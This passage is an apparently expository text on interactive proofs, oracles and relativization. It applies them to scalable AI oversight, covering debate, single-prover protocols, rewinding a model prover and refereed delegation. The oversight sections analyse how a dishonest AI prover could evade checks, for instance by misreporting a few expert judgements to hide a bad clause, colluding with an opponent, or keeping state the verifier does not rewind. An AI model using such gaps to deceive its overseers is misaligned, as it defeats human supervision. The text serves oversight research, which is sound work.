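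In 2014, Yael Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum constructed a two-message argument for all of P that needs no random oracle. It uses private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. The verifier uses this technique to send all its questions about a PCP at once, and the prover answers without learning what they are. A cheating prover can still correlate its answers, so the three researchers designed a PCP that is sound even against correlated answers. Their proof assumed that the retrieval scheme withstands attacks that take slightly more than polynomial time, but later work required only security against polynomial-time attacks.

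In 2021 Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin reduced the proof to a single message for every computation in P, given a public string generated in advance. For the table program, the prover hashes the million cells into a short digest after every step. It must then prove a billion small claims, each that one step leads from one digest to the next. Each claim has a short certificate, because a tree of hashes lets the prover justify reading or changing one cell with about 20 hashes. A batch argument proves all the claims together, and the verifier never handles a full configuration.

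Choudhuri, Jain and Jin constructed batch arguments for all of NP from an assumption called learning with errors, or LWE. Efficient batch proofs probably can't cover all of NP. In LWE, an attacker gets many linear equations about a secret list of numbers, and each equation has a small error. For instance, if the secret is (3, 5) modulo 101, one equation might give 7·3 + 2·5 as 32 instead of 31. Anyone could solve the equations by elimination if they had no errors, but no known method is fast enough when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns.

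### LWE after the lattice results of November 2026

The quantum attack on lattice problems that Anthropic published in November 2026 does not appear to threaten these arguments, because it works on structured lattices, while plain LWE corresponds to generic ones. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that structured lattices have extra algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. Most practical attacks ignore these properties, but the new attack exploits them. It becomes faster than attacks on generic lattices only when the degree, a measure of the size of each structured component, is extremely large, whereas the standardized schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

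CIRG, a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Other results in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Even for structured versions of LWE, the attack takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which is more than polynomial. It therefore contradicts only assumptions that rule out attacks somewhat slower than polynomial time, such as the assumption Kalai, Raz and Rothblum originally made about their retrieval scheme.

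A draft from August 2026 describes a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that would solve some versions of plain LWE, but researchers still disagreed in October about whether the method can work. Kilian's interactive argument does not depend on the outcome, because collision-resistant hash functions don't have to be based on lattices.

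## Why algebraic proofs fail when the computation consults an oracle

Every proof and argument so far starts from a complete description of the computation, as a formula, a circuit or a program. But some computations depend on answers that nobody can describe in this way, such as entries in a database that someone else maintains or a person's judgment of whether a paragraph is clear. Complexity theorists model the source of such answers as an oracle, a function that the parties can query but whose inner workings they don't know.

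### Computing with an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines an oracle in the standard way, as a function O that maps each string of a certain length to 0 or 1. An oracle machine is an ordinary machine that can also write down a string z and receive O(z) in a single step. A superscript O marks the resulting complexity classes, so IP^O contains the problems that have interactive proofs when the prover and the verifier can both query O.

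A theorem relativizes if, for every oracle, it stays true when all the machines it mentions can query that oracle. Only one half of IP = PSPACE relativizes, the containment of IP in PSPACE. Its proof searches through all possible conversations. If the verifier queries an oracle, the searching machine makes the same query and gets the same answer. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so PSPACE^O contains IP^O for every O. The proof that IP contains PSPACE turns the computation into polynomials, and this containment fails for some oracles.

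Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay first used oracles to test proof methods in 1975. They constructed one oracle under which P = NP and another under which P ≠ NP. A relativizing proof of either statement would have to hold under both oracles, which is impossible, so no such proof can settle the question. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow observed that hundreds of results had appeared since 1975 and that all relativized except some about interactive proofs.

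### Where sumcheck and GKR break

Suppose an oracle takes 3-bit queries and returns 1 for 001, 010 and 100, and 0 for the other five strings. The number of queries answered 1 is the sum of Õ(x) over all eight strings, where Õ is the multilinear extension of the table of answers, so the parties can try to verify it by sumcheck. The prover can compute its messages because it knows all eight answers. The verifier can do each round's check without knowing anything about the oracle.

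At the end, the verifier needs the value of Õ at a random point, such as (5, 7, 10) in the field of 101 elements. The oracle can't supply this value, because it only accepts strings of bits as queries. The value is 55, a weighted sum of the oracle's answers on all eight 3-bit strings.

A prover that claims four ones instead of three can follow the protocol exactly as if the oracle also answered 1 to 111, and it then arrives at the value 1 instead of 55. To tell which value is right, the verifier would have to query 111, but nothing in the conversation identifies that string. The verifier could query all eight strings, but with 40-bit queries there would be more than a trillion strings to check.

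GKR has the same problem at every gate that queries the oracle. Sumcheck replaces the gate's inputs with arbitrary field elements. An AND gate has the formula xy, so the verifier can compute 15 for the inputs 3 and 5. The verifier has no formula for an oracle gate.

When GKR's verifier lacks a value, it normally asks the prover and checks the reply against the layer below, but the oracle's table has no layer below it. A polynomial commitment doesn't solve this, because it binds the prover to one table without showing that every entry matches the oracle. The protocols for low-memory computations use GKR to check single steps of the machine, so they fail when a step queries the oracle.

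### No protocol can check a parity with few queries

These failures might only mean that oracles need a different kind of protocol. A short argument rules this out for some computations.

Suppose a computation queries an oracle at N fixed strings and outputs the parity of the answers, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even, and an interactive proof lets a verifier check that the parity is odd with at most q queries. The verifier accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3.

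1. Take any oracle A with odd parity. The honest prover for A convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3.
2. Let Q_i be the probability that the verifier queries the i-th string in that conversation. These N probabilities add up to the expected number of queries, which is at most q. At least one of them is therefore at most q/N. Choose i so that Q_i is that small.
3. Let B be the oracle that differs from A only in its i-th answer. The parity of B is even, so the claim is now false.
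4. When the real oracle is B, a cheating prover can use the honest prover's strategy for A. For the same coin tosses, the conversation goes exactly as it would have gone with A, unless the verifier queries the i-th string.
5. The verifier therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/N. Soundness allows at most 1/3, so q must be at least N/3.

For a million answers, the verifier needs at least 333,334 queries. With 1,000 queries, it detects the changed answer with probability at most 0.1 percent. The argument holds for any number of rounds, any message length and any running time of either party, even if the verifier keeps its coins secret. Using several cooperating provers doesn't help, because they can all use their honest strategies for A.

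Limiting the cheating prover's computing power makes little difference. The cheat runs the honest prover's program but changes the oracle's answer on one string, i. If the oracle's answers are random, the cheat can choose i at random. The altered oracle is then a random oracle with odd parity and contains no information about i, so on average the verifier queries i with probability at most q/N. Interactive arguments are therefore no better than interactive proofs at checking parities.

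Up to a constant factor, a simple protocol achieves the probability q/N for q = 1. The prover states the parity of each half of the list. The verifier checks that the two parities fit the claim, picks a half at random and continues with it until one answer is left, which it queries. If the original claim is false, at least one of the two halves is false at each stage, so the verifier catches the prover with probability at least 1/N. (With a second prover to say which half is false, it could find the error every time.)

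### From parity to complexity classes

The same cheat works for the claim that an oracle answers 0 to every string of length n. This is a coNP claim, meaning that a false one has a short refutation, here a single string to which the oracle answers 1. If exactly one of the 2^n strings is such a string, a prover can behave as if there were none. A polynomial-time verifier makes only polynomially many queries, so it will almost never find that string.

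In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser published an oracle under which some coNP problem has no interactive proof. They conjectured that some coNP problems also have none without an oracle. Lund and colleagues disproved this the following year by finding interactive proofs for all of coNP.

According to Fortnow, earlier oracle results helped researchers find the method. Noam Nisan had discovered a multi-prover proof for a problem that has no such proof relative to some oracle. His proof therefore had to use a technique that does not relativize, and Lund, Fortnow and Karloff worked out how to use that technique with one prover.

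Fortnow and Sipser designed an oracle that separates IP from PSPACE. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that an oracle with random answers also separates them. The proof uses the parity of the oracle's answers to all strings of length n. A machine with little memory can compute this parity by querying the strings in turn and storing the running parity in one bit, so the problem is in PSPACE^O.

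Any given verifier gives the wrong verdict at every sufficiently large length for at least a third of the possible tables of answers, whatever the oracle answers on shorter strings. The chance that it is right at all of i such lengths, spaced far enough apart, is at most (2/3)^i, which tends to zero as i grows. There are countably many verifiers, so with probability 1 all of them fail.

Chang and colleagues also proved that, with probability 1, some coNP problem has no interactive proof relative to a random oracle. Such an oracle almost always answers 1 to some string of length n, so they needed a different claim. They took 2^(n/2) blocks of n/2 strings each and claimed that no block has the answer 1 for every string. For n = 40, there are about a million blocks of 20 strings. The claim is true for about 37 percent of oracles, and for another 37 percent it is violated by exactly one block,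 which the verifier would have to find.

The results refuted the random oracle hypothesis, a conjecture by Charles Bennett and John Gill that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. Small changes in a definition can also reverse the outcome. Chang and colleagues considered proofs in which the verifier need only accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below 1/2, however small the difference. For every oracle, the problems that have such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE.

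The protocol halves a computation the way the parity protocol halves a list. The prover names the middle configuration, and the verifier picks a random half to continue with. They repeat this until one step remains, which the verifier can check with at most one oracle query. The protocol relativizes, but for a run of 2^30 steps it guarantees only about a one-in-a-billion chance of catching a false claim, so the verifier would need about a billion repetitions to rely on it.

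### What an oracle result means

If a statement fails relative to some oracle, no relativizing proof can establish it, but the statement may still be true. IP = PSPACE is true and fails relative to some oracles, so researchers wanted to know which ingredient of its proof didn't relativize.

Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani suggested local checkability in 1992. A checker can verify the record of an ordinary computation by looking at many small pieces, each about log n bits long. A query to an oracle may be much longer, so a checker that handles only log n bits can't write it down. Fortnow replied that this restriction was artificial. If the checker can point to the place in the record where the query is written, local checkability holds for every oracle.

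Fortnow instead attributed the failure to the algebra, and supported this with a theorem. Any oracle can be extended to also answer queries about the multilinear extension of its own table, and IP equals PSPACE again relative to the extended oracle. In the 3-bit example, the verifier could ask the extended oracle for the value at (5, 7, 10) and receive 55.

Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization* (2009), developed this idea into a second test of proof methods. To test a result that one class contains another, they give the machines of the smaller class an oracle, and those of the larger class both the oracle and a low-degree extension of it. The result algebrizes if it holds for every oracle and every such extension. IP = PSPACE algebrizes, although it does not relativize. Aaronson and Wigderson also showed that no proof that algebrizes can settle P versus NP in either direction.

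Fortnow warned against drawing further conclusions from random oracles. A random oracle contains a lot of information, and one can design problems to exploit it, as the parity problem does. The ordinary world corresponds to an empty oracle, which contains no information.

### Written proofs and short arguments

Probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) have the same weakness. Fortnow constructed an oracle under which, for every fixed k, some NP problem has no PCP that a polynomial-time verifier can check by reading about n^k bits. In this problem, the certificate is a string of length n^(2k) to which the oracle answers 1. A verifier that reads n^k bits of the proof has too little information to find that string, so it usually can't query it.

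Chiesa and Liu (2020) proved stronger limits for computations that query a random oracle. No PCP for general t-step computations of this kind has a verifier whose running time grows more slowly than t. If the computation also needs a certificate, the number of places the verifier reads in the proof can't grow more slowly than t either.

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) extends these limits to interactive and non-interactive arguments. In general, the number of oracle queries the verifier makes must grow at least in proportion to t. For computations with a certificate, the length of the prover's messages must instead grow at least in proportion to t.

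These limits matter for systems that shorten a proof by writing a second, outer proof that a verifier accepted the first. If the security analysis treats that verifier's hash function as a random oracle, the outer proof is about a computation that queries a random oracle, and no short argument covers all such computations. To build the outer proof, designers write the hash function as an ordinary circuit, but then the original analysis no longer applies. Barbara and colleagues note that some oracles with more structure, such as one that signs its answers, allow short arguments.

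### Quantum computations and a question from 1989

All these separations use problems that are hard to solve with an oracle, at least when the number of relevant strings is exponential. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time. Without an oracle, every problem in BQP has an interactive proof, because PSPACE contains BQP. Whether this remains true with every oracle was open until September 2026, when Bouland, Huang and colleagues, in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*, constructed an oracle under which some problem in BQP has no interactive proof.

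The argument uses a problem called Forrelation. Two functions f and g assign 1 or −1 to each of N = 2^n strings, and the problem is to determine how well g matches the Fourier transform of f. The forrelation is the average, over all strings, of the transform's value times g's value. For example, with four strings, the transform of f = (1, 1, 1, −1) is also (1, 1, 1, −1), so the forrelation is 1 if g = (1, 1, 1, −1) and 1/2 if g = (1, 1, 1, 1). A quantum computer can distinguish correlated pairs from random ones with a few queries.

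Cheating by changing one answer doesn't work here, because that changes the forrelation by at most 2/√N. Bouland and colleagues instead compare two ways of choosing the oracle. The first chooses all the values of f and g independently at random. The second draws N numbers from a normal distribution and uses their signs as f and the signs of their Fourier transform as g.

For any polynomial-time verifier, the best prover's chance of success differs between the two cases by an amount exponentially small in n. This chance is a tree of averages over the verifier's coins and maxima over the prover's replies. Bouland and colleagues approximate the maxima with smooth functions and show that correlations as weak as those between single values of f and g barely change the result.

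In November, Oral and Podder (2026) showed in *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* that the result holds even for problems that a quantum computer solves without error. Here the forrelation is promised to be exactly 1/2 or −1/2. One outcome of a standard quantum test then has probability p = 3/4 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Amplification with two more queries changes p to p(3 − 4p)², which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

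*A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an interactive proof for every problem in BQP that works with any oracle. The proof uses several provers that can't communicate with one another, because a single prover can't do this. It starts from an exponentially long text that describes the state of the quantum computer after each step. A quantum state assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each string x. The text lists probabilities and phases, which the verifier can use to compute the amplitude of any x or to pick an x with the probability that a measurement would give it.

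To check a step, the verifier picks a few strings in this way and compares their amplitudes before and after. If the step queries the oracle, the amplitude of x changes sign when O(x) = 1 and stays the same otherwise, so the verifier only has to query x itself. Unlike sumcheck, the protocol needs the oracle's values only on bit strings.

The whole text is too long to send, and a single prover that sees every question can adapt its answers to them. The verifier therefore asks one prover for all the entries it wants to read and a second prover for one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answers amount to a fixed text.

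Together, the two results give an oracle under which proofs with several provers are more powerful than proofs with one. Fortnow had asked for such an oracle on page 40 of a 1989 doctoral thesis, before anyone knew how powerful either kind of proof was.

The new proof is not doubly efficient, because its provers seem to need far more power than a quantum computer has. It is still an open question whether an efficient quantum prover can convince a classical verifier without cryptographic assumptions. The result of Bouland and colleagues implies that a proof with a single prover would have to use a technique that does not relativize.

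### Must a result relativize to matter for AI safety?

Some AI safety researchers want to use interactive proofs to supervise AI systems on tasks that are too long for people to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. An expert can judge any single passage, but having experts read every contract closely during training would cost too much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the expert as an oracle and the model as the prover, and count how many of the expert's judgements the verifier needs.

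The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute concludes that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions, but nobody can write human judgement as a circuit or evaluate it at a field element. Even if people did give answers at such points, the answers would not fit a low-degree polynomial. The team calls its rule a heuristic and makes an exception for tasks where something more precise than a person can do the checking. It also considers relativization insufficient on its own.

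Complexity theorists such as Fortnow add an oracle to find out which proof methods could settle a question about ordinary computations, but in the contract example the oracle is part of the task. The parity argument therefore applies directly to some tasks. If changing any single judgement would make a true claim false, a verifier with one prover, or with several that cooperate, must itself ask for at least a third of the judgements. Competing provers can avoid this limit.

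In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues object that human judgement is not an arbitrary oracle. The impossibility results rely on computations whose output changes if a single answer does. People make mistakes, so a procedure that depends on every one of their answers would be unreliable. For example, if a judge is wrong 1 percent of the time, the parity of 100 judgements is correct only about 57 percent of the time. A sensible procedure should tolerate a few wrong answers, which allows a verifier to rely on spot checks. The oracle may also have enough structure for algebraic methods to work. They construct single-prover protocols for both situations.

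The objection is less convincing for the contract than for parity, because one bad clause can cost millions. The claim that all 1,000 passages are sound depends on every judgement, much like the coNP claim that an oracle never answers 1. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people about each passage and taking the majority, which protects against honest mistakes. But with five judges per passage, a dishonest prover can hide a bad clause by misreporting three of the 5,000 answers, a smaller fraction than the one in 1,000 needed with one judge.

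## Single-prover proofs that tolerate an oracle

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen and colleagues, July 2026) gives single-prover protocols that avoid the limit on checking parities by requiring either a computation that tolerates some wrong answers or an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial.

### Robust computations

The protocols apply to Boolean circuits with ℓ gates that query the oracle. These gates form d levels, and a query may depend only on the input and on answers from earlier levels. If there is one level, the input alone determines all the queries, and the circuit is non-adaptive. The prover claims that the circuit outputs 1. Both parties can query the oracle, but the verifier should make far fewer than ℓ queries.

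A circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever someone changes at most εℓ of the oracle's answers. If the circuit has several levels, a changed answer can alter later queries. The oracle answers these new queries correctly, and only the deliberate changes count towards the limit.

Parity is never robust, because changing one answer flips it. But suppose a circuit makes a million yes-or-no queries and outputs 1 if more than half the answers are yes. If 400,000 answers are yes, changing any 100,000 answers leaves at most 500,000 yeses, which is not more than half, so the circuit withstands changes to a fraction ε = 0.1 of the answers. If 499,000 are yes, it withstands only ε = 0.001, because 1,001 changes can flip the output.

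To turn 400,000 votes into a majority, a prover has to give at least 100,001 false answers. If it must fix its answers in advance, each random spot-check has a more than 10 percent chance of finding a lie. The chance that every check misses is about 12 percent with 20 checks and below one in a trillion with 264.

For a plain majority vote, the verifier doesn't need a prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verifier can estimate the vote itself by sampling some of the answers. If the winning side has at least 60 percent of the vote, about 1,400 samples give the same one-in-a-trillion chance of error. A prover becomes useful when the circuit processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier answers.

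### When the input determines the queries

Let Q be the transcript, a list of all ℓ queries with their answers. An ordinary circuit can compute the output from the input and Q. If the true output is 0, robustness means that the true transcript differs in more than εℓ places from every transcript that leads to 1. An interactive proof of proximity lets the verifier detect such a difference by reading a few entries of Q, but those reads must be reliable, and here only the prover has Q. The protocol for non-adaptive circuits therefore adds two checks.

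1. The prover queries the oracle and writes down Q. The parties run a proof of proximity for the claim that Q leads to the output 1. At the end, the verifier has a list of about 1/ε entries that it needs to read.
2. The prover sends these entries. The verifier puts each query to the oracle and compares the answers.
3. The parties use GKR to check that the circuit really makes these queries at these gates.

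Without the GKR check, a prover could replace a question about a defective contract clause with one about a harmless clause and report the expert's true answer to the replacement. GKR can check the queries because the part of the circuit that computes them contains no oracle gates.

An entry that passes both checks is almost certainly the true entry. The proof of proximity therefore works as if the verifier had read the true transcript, and the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability.

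### When queries depend on earlier answers

Suppose a circuit first queries an expert about which of 1,000 clauses are unusual, then about the details of those clauses in order. The detailed questions depend on the expert's earlier answers, so GKR can't check them.

A second proof of proximity, checking that the detailed questions follow from the earlier answers, would not be enough, because the list of questions may not be robust even if the final output is. If one more clause near the beginning counts as unusual, every later question moves down by one place. The proof of proximity shows only that *some* set of answers close to the true one leads to the questions the prover sent. There may be many such sets, and the prover can pick one after it learns which entries the verifier will read.

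To prevent this, Chen and colleagues have the prover start by sending a checksum of each level's transcript. Each checksum is long enough that, among the transcripts close to any given one, at most one matches it. The true first-level transcript is fixed, so at most one transcript near it matches the first checksum. That transcript determines the next level's queries, and the oracle determines their answers, so again at most one nearby transcript matches. The same reasoning applies at every later level.

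The parties run one proof of proximity per level, from the last level back to the first, and then use GKR for the first-level queries. If the verifier accepts, the transcript the prover defended almost certainly differs from an honest run by at most εℓ deliberate changes, so the claimed output is correct by robustness.

The checksums grow with ε. For a million answers and ε = 0.1, a checksum of the length given in the proof would be longer than the transcript. A circuit that withstands 100,000 changes also withstands 1,000, so the parties can instead run the protocol with ε = 0.001. This makes the checksums a hundred times shorter, but the verifier needs about a hundred times as many queries.

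A third protocol uses cryptography to avoid long checksums. The prover compresses the whole transcript with a tree of hashes and sends the short hash at its root. It then uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a transcript with this hash that leads to the output 1. This statement doesn't involve the oracle, so an ordinary argument suffices. Finally, the verifier picks 2/ε random entries, the prover reveals them, and the verifier checks them with the oracle.

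### Oracles that are polynomials

The fourth protocol requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that both parties can query at any field element, but it makes no assumption about robustness, so it can even verify a parity.

For example, suppose the oracle is O(z) = z² + 1 over the field of 101 elements, and the computation queries it at 3 and then at 5. The prover encodes the queries in the polynomial G(z) = 2z + 1, where G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. It encodes the answers in F(z) = O(G(z)) = 4z² + 4z + 2, where F(1) = 10 and F(2) = 26. It commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's protocol to prove that the computation accepts with these queries and answers.

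The verifier then picks a random point, such as 10. The prover reveals G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 38, with proofs that both values match the commitments. The verifier makes its only query, O(21), and gets 442, which is 38 modulo 101.

A prover could claim that the second answer is 27 by committing to 4z² + 5z + 1 instead of F. This polynomial equals 47 at z = 10, so the verifier rejects. Any false polynomial of degree at most 2 agrees with O(G(z)) at no more than two of the 101 points. With S queries and an oracle of degree k, the chance that a false polynomial passes is at most Sk/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field.

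Chen and colleagues suggest treating a database this way, replacing its table of entries with the table's low-degree extension. But a website returns only its actual entries, so someone would have to compute the extension's other values, and the verifier would have to trust the results. The method therefore suits a database with a cooperative owner better than the open web.

Reducing many queries to one by interpolation is an older technique. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner used it in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds* (2022) for an oracle that is a *random* low-degree polynomial. Assuming collision-resistant hash functions exist, they constructed short one-message arguments for every NP computation that queries this oracle. Chiesa and Liu had shown that no efficient PCPs exist for such computations, and had taken this as evidence that short arguments don't exist either.

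In the 2022 work, the oracle replaces the hash function inside a proof system, so that one proof can certify the verifier of another. A trusted party or a hardware device could provide such an oracle, but a common hash function converted into a polynomial would have a degree of at least about 2^25. In the 2026 protocol, the oracle is part of the task and can be any fixed polynomial of low degree.

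### What the protocols cost

The table omits logarithmic factors, the length of the queries and factors that depend on the security level. D is the circuit's depth and n is the length of its input.

| Setting | Soundness | Verifier's time | Oracle queries | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, non-adaptive | statistical | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| ε-robust, d levels | statistical | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
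| ε-robust, any number of levels | computational | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | computational | n | 1 | log n |

Even with the best choice of ε, the non-adaptive protocol with statistical soundness takes the verifier at least about √(ℓD) steps. If the depth is as large as the number of oracle gates, the verifier makes fewer queries but saves little time.

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues removed this dependence on depth by letting the verifier rewind the prover. If the prover is an AI model running on a machine that the verifier controls, the verifier can save the model's state and restore it later. Once the prover has fixed its transcript, the verifier asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover can't adapt its answers to earlier questions because restoring the state erases them.

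This serves the same purpose as the hash tree but uses no cryptography, and the guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. After reading the circuit once in advance, the verifier needs about n + 1/ε steps for a one-bit output. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on majority votes by an image classifier that sees six pixels of a handwritten digit at a time. The number of votes ranged from 256 to 67 million, and ε was about 0.3. The verifier needed a median of 74 to 80 queries for an error of 2^(-40). On the largest circuits, the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct evaluation that looked up the classifier's answers in a table.

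### Is human judgement robust?

Some long tasks are plausibly robust. If an essay's grade is the average of 1,000 judgements about its paragraphs, ten wrong judgements barely change it. But checking a contract or looking for gaps in a mathematical proof may depend on a single judgement. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks meet their condition.

It is also unclear who could certify ε, because the circuit alone doesn't determine it. Suppose a non-adaptive circuit makes ℓ different queries and its output depends on the answers. If we start with answers that produce 0 and change them one at a time into answers that produce 1, one of the changes must flip the output, so the circuit is not robust for every oracle. Whether it is robust for the actual oracle depends on answers the verifier doesn't have.

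Guan and colleagues could calculate ε exactly because they had already computed all the classifier's answers. They also chose 50 images for which ε was at least 1/8 on the smallest circuit. If a verifier has to guess ε and assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.001, twenty spot-checks can miss a false majority 98 percent of the time.

Redundancy can't make every task robust. In the example with five judges per passage, the prover could still hide one bad clause despite the majority vote. With r judges for each of N passages, the prover needs to change only about r/2 of the rN answers to do this, a fraction of roughly 1/(2N) however large r is. The verifier then needs about 2N queries to detect the change, more than the N judgements it was meant to avoid.

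Overlapping questions would work better. If each question asks whether a random half of the contract contains a bad clause, one bad clause changes about half the answers. But the expert has to read half the contract to answer each question.

Inconsistent answers cause a different problem, because the protocols treat the oracle as a fixed function. A prover usually can't ask a human expert a million questions, so it would have to predict the answers. If its predictions match the expert's answers 99 percent of the time, an honest prover has an 18 percent chance of failing at least one of 20 checks and a 93 percent chance of failing at least one of 264. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but the published theorems don't cover protocols that do.

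Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle signs each answer together with the question, as in Goldwasser and Kalai's *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026). The prover can then show in one short message that every answer it used has a valid signature, and the verifier makes no queries. This works well for a database that can sign its responses automatically. A human expert would have to make and sign every judgement in the computation, so the method would save the verifier time without reducing the expert's work.

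Goldwasser and Kalai obtain one-message arguments without signatures for robust computations with limited memory, but the verifier needs a secret key that hides which answers it will check. They also prove that a deterministic verifier without secrets can't do the same for robust computations in general. Even for a majority vote, such a verifier needs either a number of queries proportional to the number of votes or public setup data about as long as the input.

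### One prover or two

In a debate, two provers argue for opposite answers before the verifier. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires both provers to have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them to be truthful. They worry most about the last requirement, because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Guan and colleagues add that supervision matters most when we don't know whether we can trust any model.

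A defender of debate can reply that the verifier doesn't need to know in advance which model is truthful. If training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes, it is enough for honesty to be a winning strategy. The objection about equal ability is also weaker against Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocols. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that their definition requires the honest side to win even against opponents with unlimited computing power.

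Debate can also handle parities and other fragile computations, and its verifier doesn't have to estimate ε. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier does substantially more work in the July protocols than in debate.

Single-prover protocols also need an honest prover, since otherwise nobody can convince the verifier of true claims. But if the prover is dishonest and the computation is robust, the verifier almost always rejects its false claims. In a debate, the verifier may accept a false answer if the opponent colludes or misses the error. The same can happen with a single prover if the verifier has overestimated ε, and there is no opponent who might point out the error.

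## Refereed delegation between two competing servers

In refereed delegation, a client gives the same computation to two servers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers match, the client accepts the answer. Otherwise, a weak referee, often the client itself, questions both servers and decides which one is right.

A single-prover protocol protects the verifier even if everyone else is dishonest. Refereed delegation lacks this protection, but it works for any program, and the honest server does little more work than running the program.

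Proofs with several cooperating provers, such as the one for quantum computations, assume instead that the provers can't communicate once the questions begin, though all of them may lie and may plan their lies together beforehand. Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues (2014) studied how efficient such proofs can be in practice in *Verifiable computation using multiple provers*. A client on the internet can hardly stop two servers from talking to each other, but with competing servers it doesn't have to, because an honest server won't pass on the questions it receives.

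### Refereed games

Complexity theorists studied the same setting as a game before anyone used it for delegation. In the game, two provers with unlimited computing power try to convince a polynomial-time referee, one that a claim is true and the other that it is false.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe a simple game of this kind. One player claims that a directed graph with 2^n + 1 vertices has a route from s to t. In each round, this player names a vertex halfway along the route, and the other player chooses which half to dispute. After n rounds, at most one edge remains, and the referee can check whether it is in the graph.

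If the vertices are a machine's configurations and the edges are its steps, this is the halving protocol from the section on oracles, except that an opponent chooses which half to check instead of the verifier flipping a coin. Coin flips rarely lead to the false step, but an opponent that knows the true run can choose a false half every time.

A computation with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, so the game may take polynomially many rounds. In *Making Games Short* (1997), Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian reduced the game to a single round, in which the referee sends each prover one message and each prover replies. Kol and Raz (2014) note in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* that one-round games are known to decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and games with polynomially many rounds exactly those in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.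 A single prover can't go beyond PSPACE, even with polynomially many rounds.

In the one-round game, each prover sees only its own questions, so the referee can check a polynomial from one prover at a point that only the other prover has seen. But the honest provers may need more than polynomial time even for computations with logarithmic memory, which makes the original game unsuitable for delegation.

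### Finding a disputed step

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gives a protocol for every efficiently computable function. Both servers run the program. If their answers differ, the referee searches for a step on which they disagree and carries out only that step itself.

In the earlier example, the machine replaces x with x² + 1 modulo 101, starting from 1 and running for eight steps. The honest server answers 55 and the dishonest one answers 96. The referee repeatedly asks both servers for the configuration in the middle of the disputed stretch, a method called bisection.

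| Configuration after | Honest server | Dishonest server | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 55 | 96 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 steps | 71 | 71 | 4 to 8 |
| 6 steps | 65 | 66 | 4 to 6 |
| 5 steps | 93 | 93 | 5 to 6 |

The referee computes 93² + 1, which is 65 modulo 101, and rejects the server that reported 66.

The search always ends at such a step. The servers agree on the starting configuration, because the program and the input determine it, and they disagree on the final one. Whatever they report for the middle, there is always a half where they agree at the start and disagree at the end. The step need not be the dishonest server's first error, since that server can make up any configurations it likes.

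### Merkle trees

In this example, a configuration is a single small number. Real programs may use gigabytes of memory, so the servers send only a short hash of each configuration, computed with a Merkle tree whose leaves are the memory cells. A hash function combines neighbouring leaves in pairs, then repeatedly combines the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

For four cells a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)), where H is the hash function. To prove the content of c, a server sends c, d and H(a, b). The referee recomputes the root from these values and compares it with the root it already has. If the program then changes c, the referee can compute the new root from the same d and H(a, b).

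### A dispute over 2^40 steps

Suppose a program runs for 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and uses 2^30 memory cells. Bisection takes 40 rounds. Each server sends one hash per round and one for the final configuration, so together they send 82 hashes, or 2,624 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Sending whole configurations instead would make the hash function unnecessary, but at eight bytes per cell, the 82 configurations would total about 700 gigabytes.

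For the last step, each server sends the content of the memory cell that the step uses and the 30 hashes that connect the cell to the root. The referee computes 30 hashes to check a cell, carries out one instruction and computes another 30 hashes to get the new root. A few more hashes cover the processor's registers and the instruction.

The honest server has to produce configurations from the middle of its run. It can save the last configuration on which the servers agreed and run the program from there to each new midpoint. These reruns take 2^39 + 2^38 + … + 1 steps, so a dispute adds less than one full run, plus the time to hash the memory.

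The referee can also finish in only four rounds by splitting the disputed stretch into 1,024 parts each time instead of two, but the servers then send about 260 kilobytes of hashes.

### Why the honest server wins

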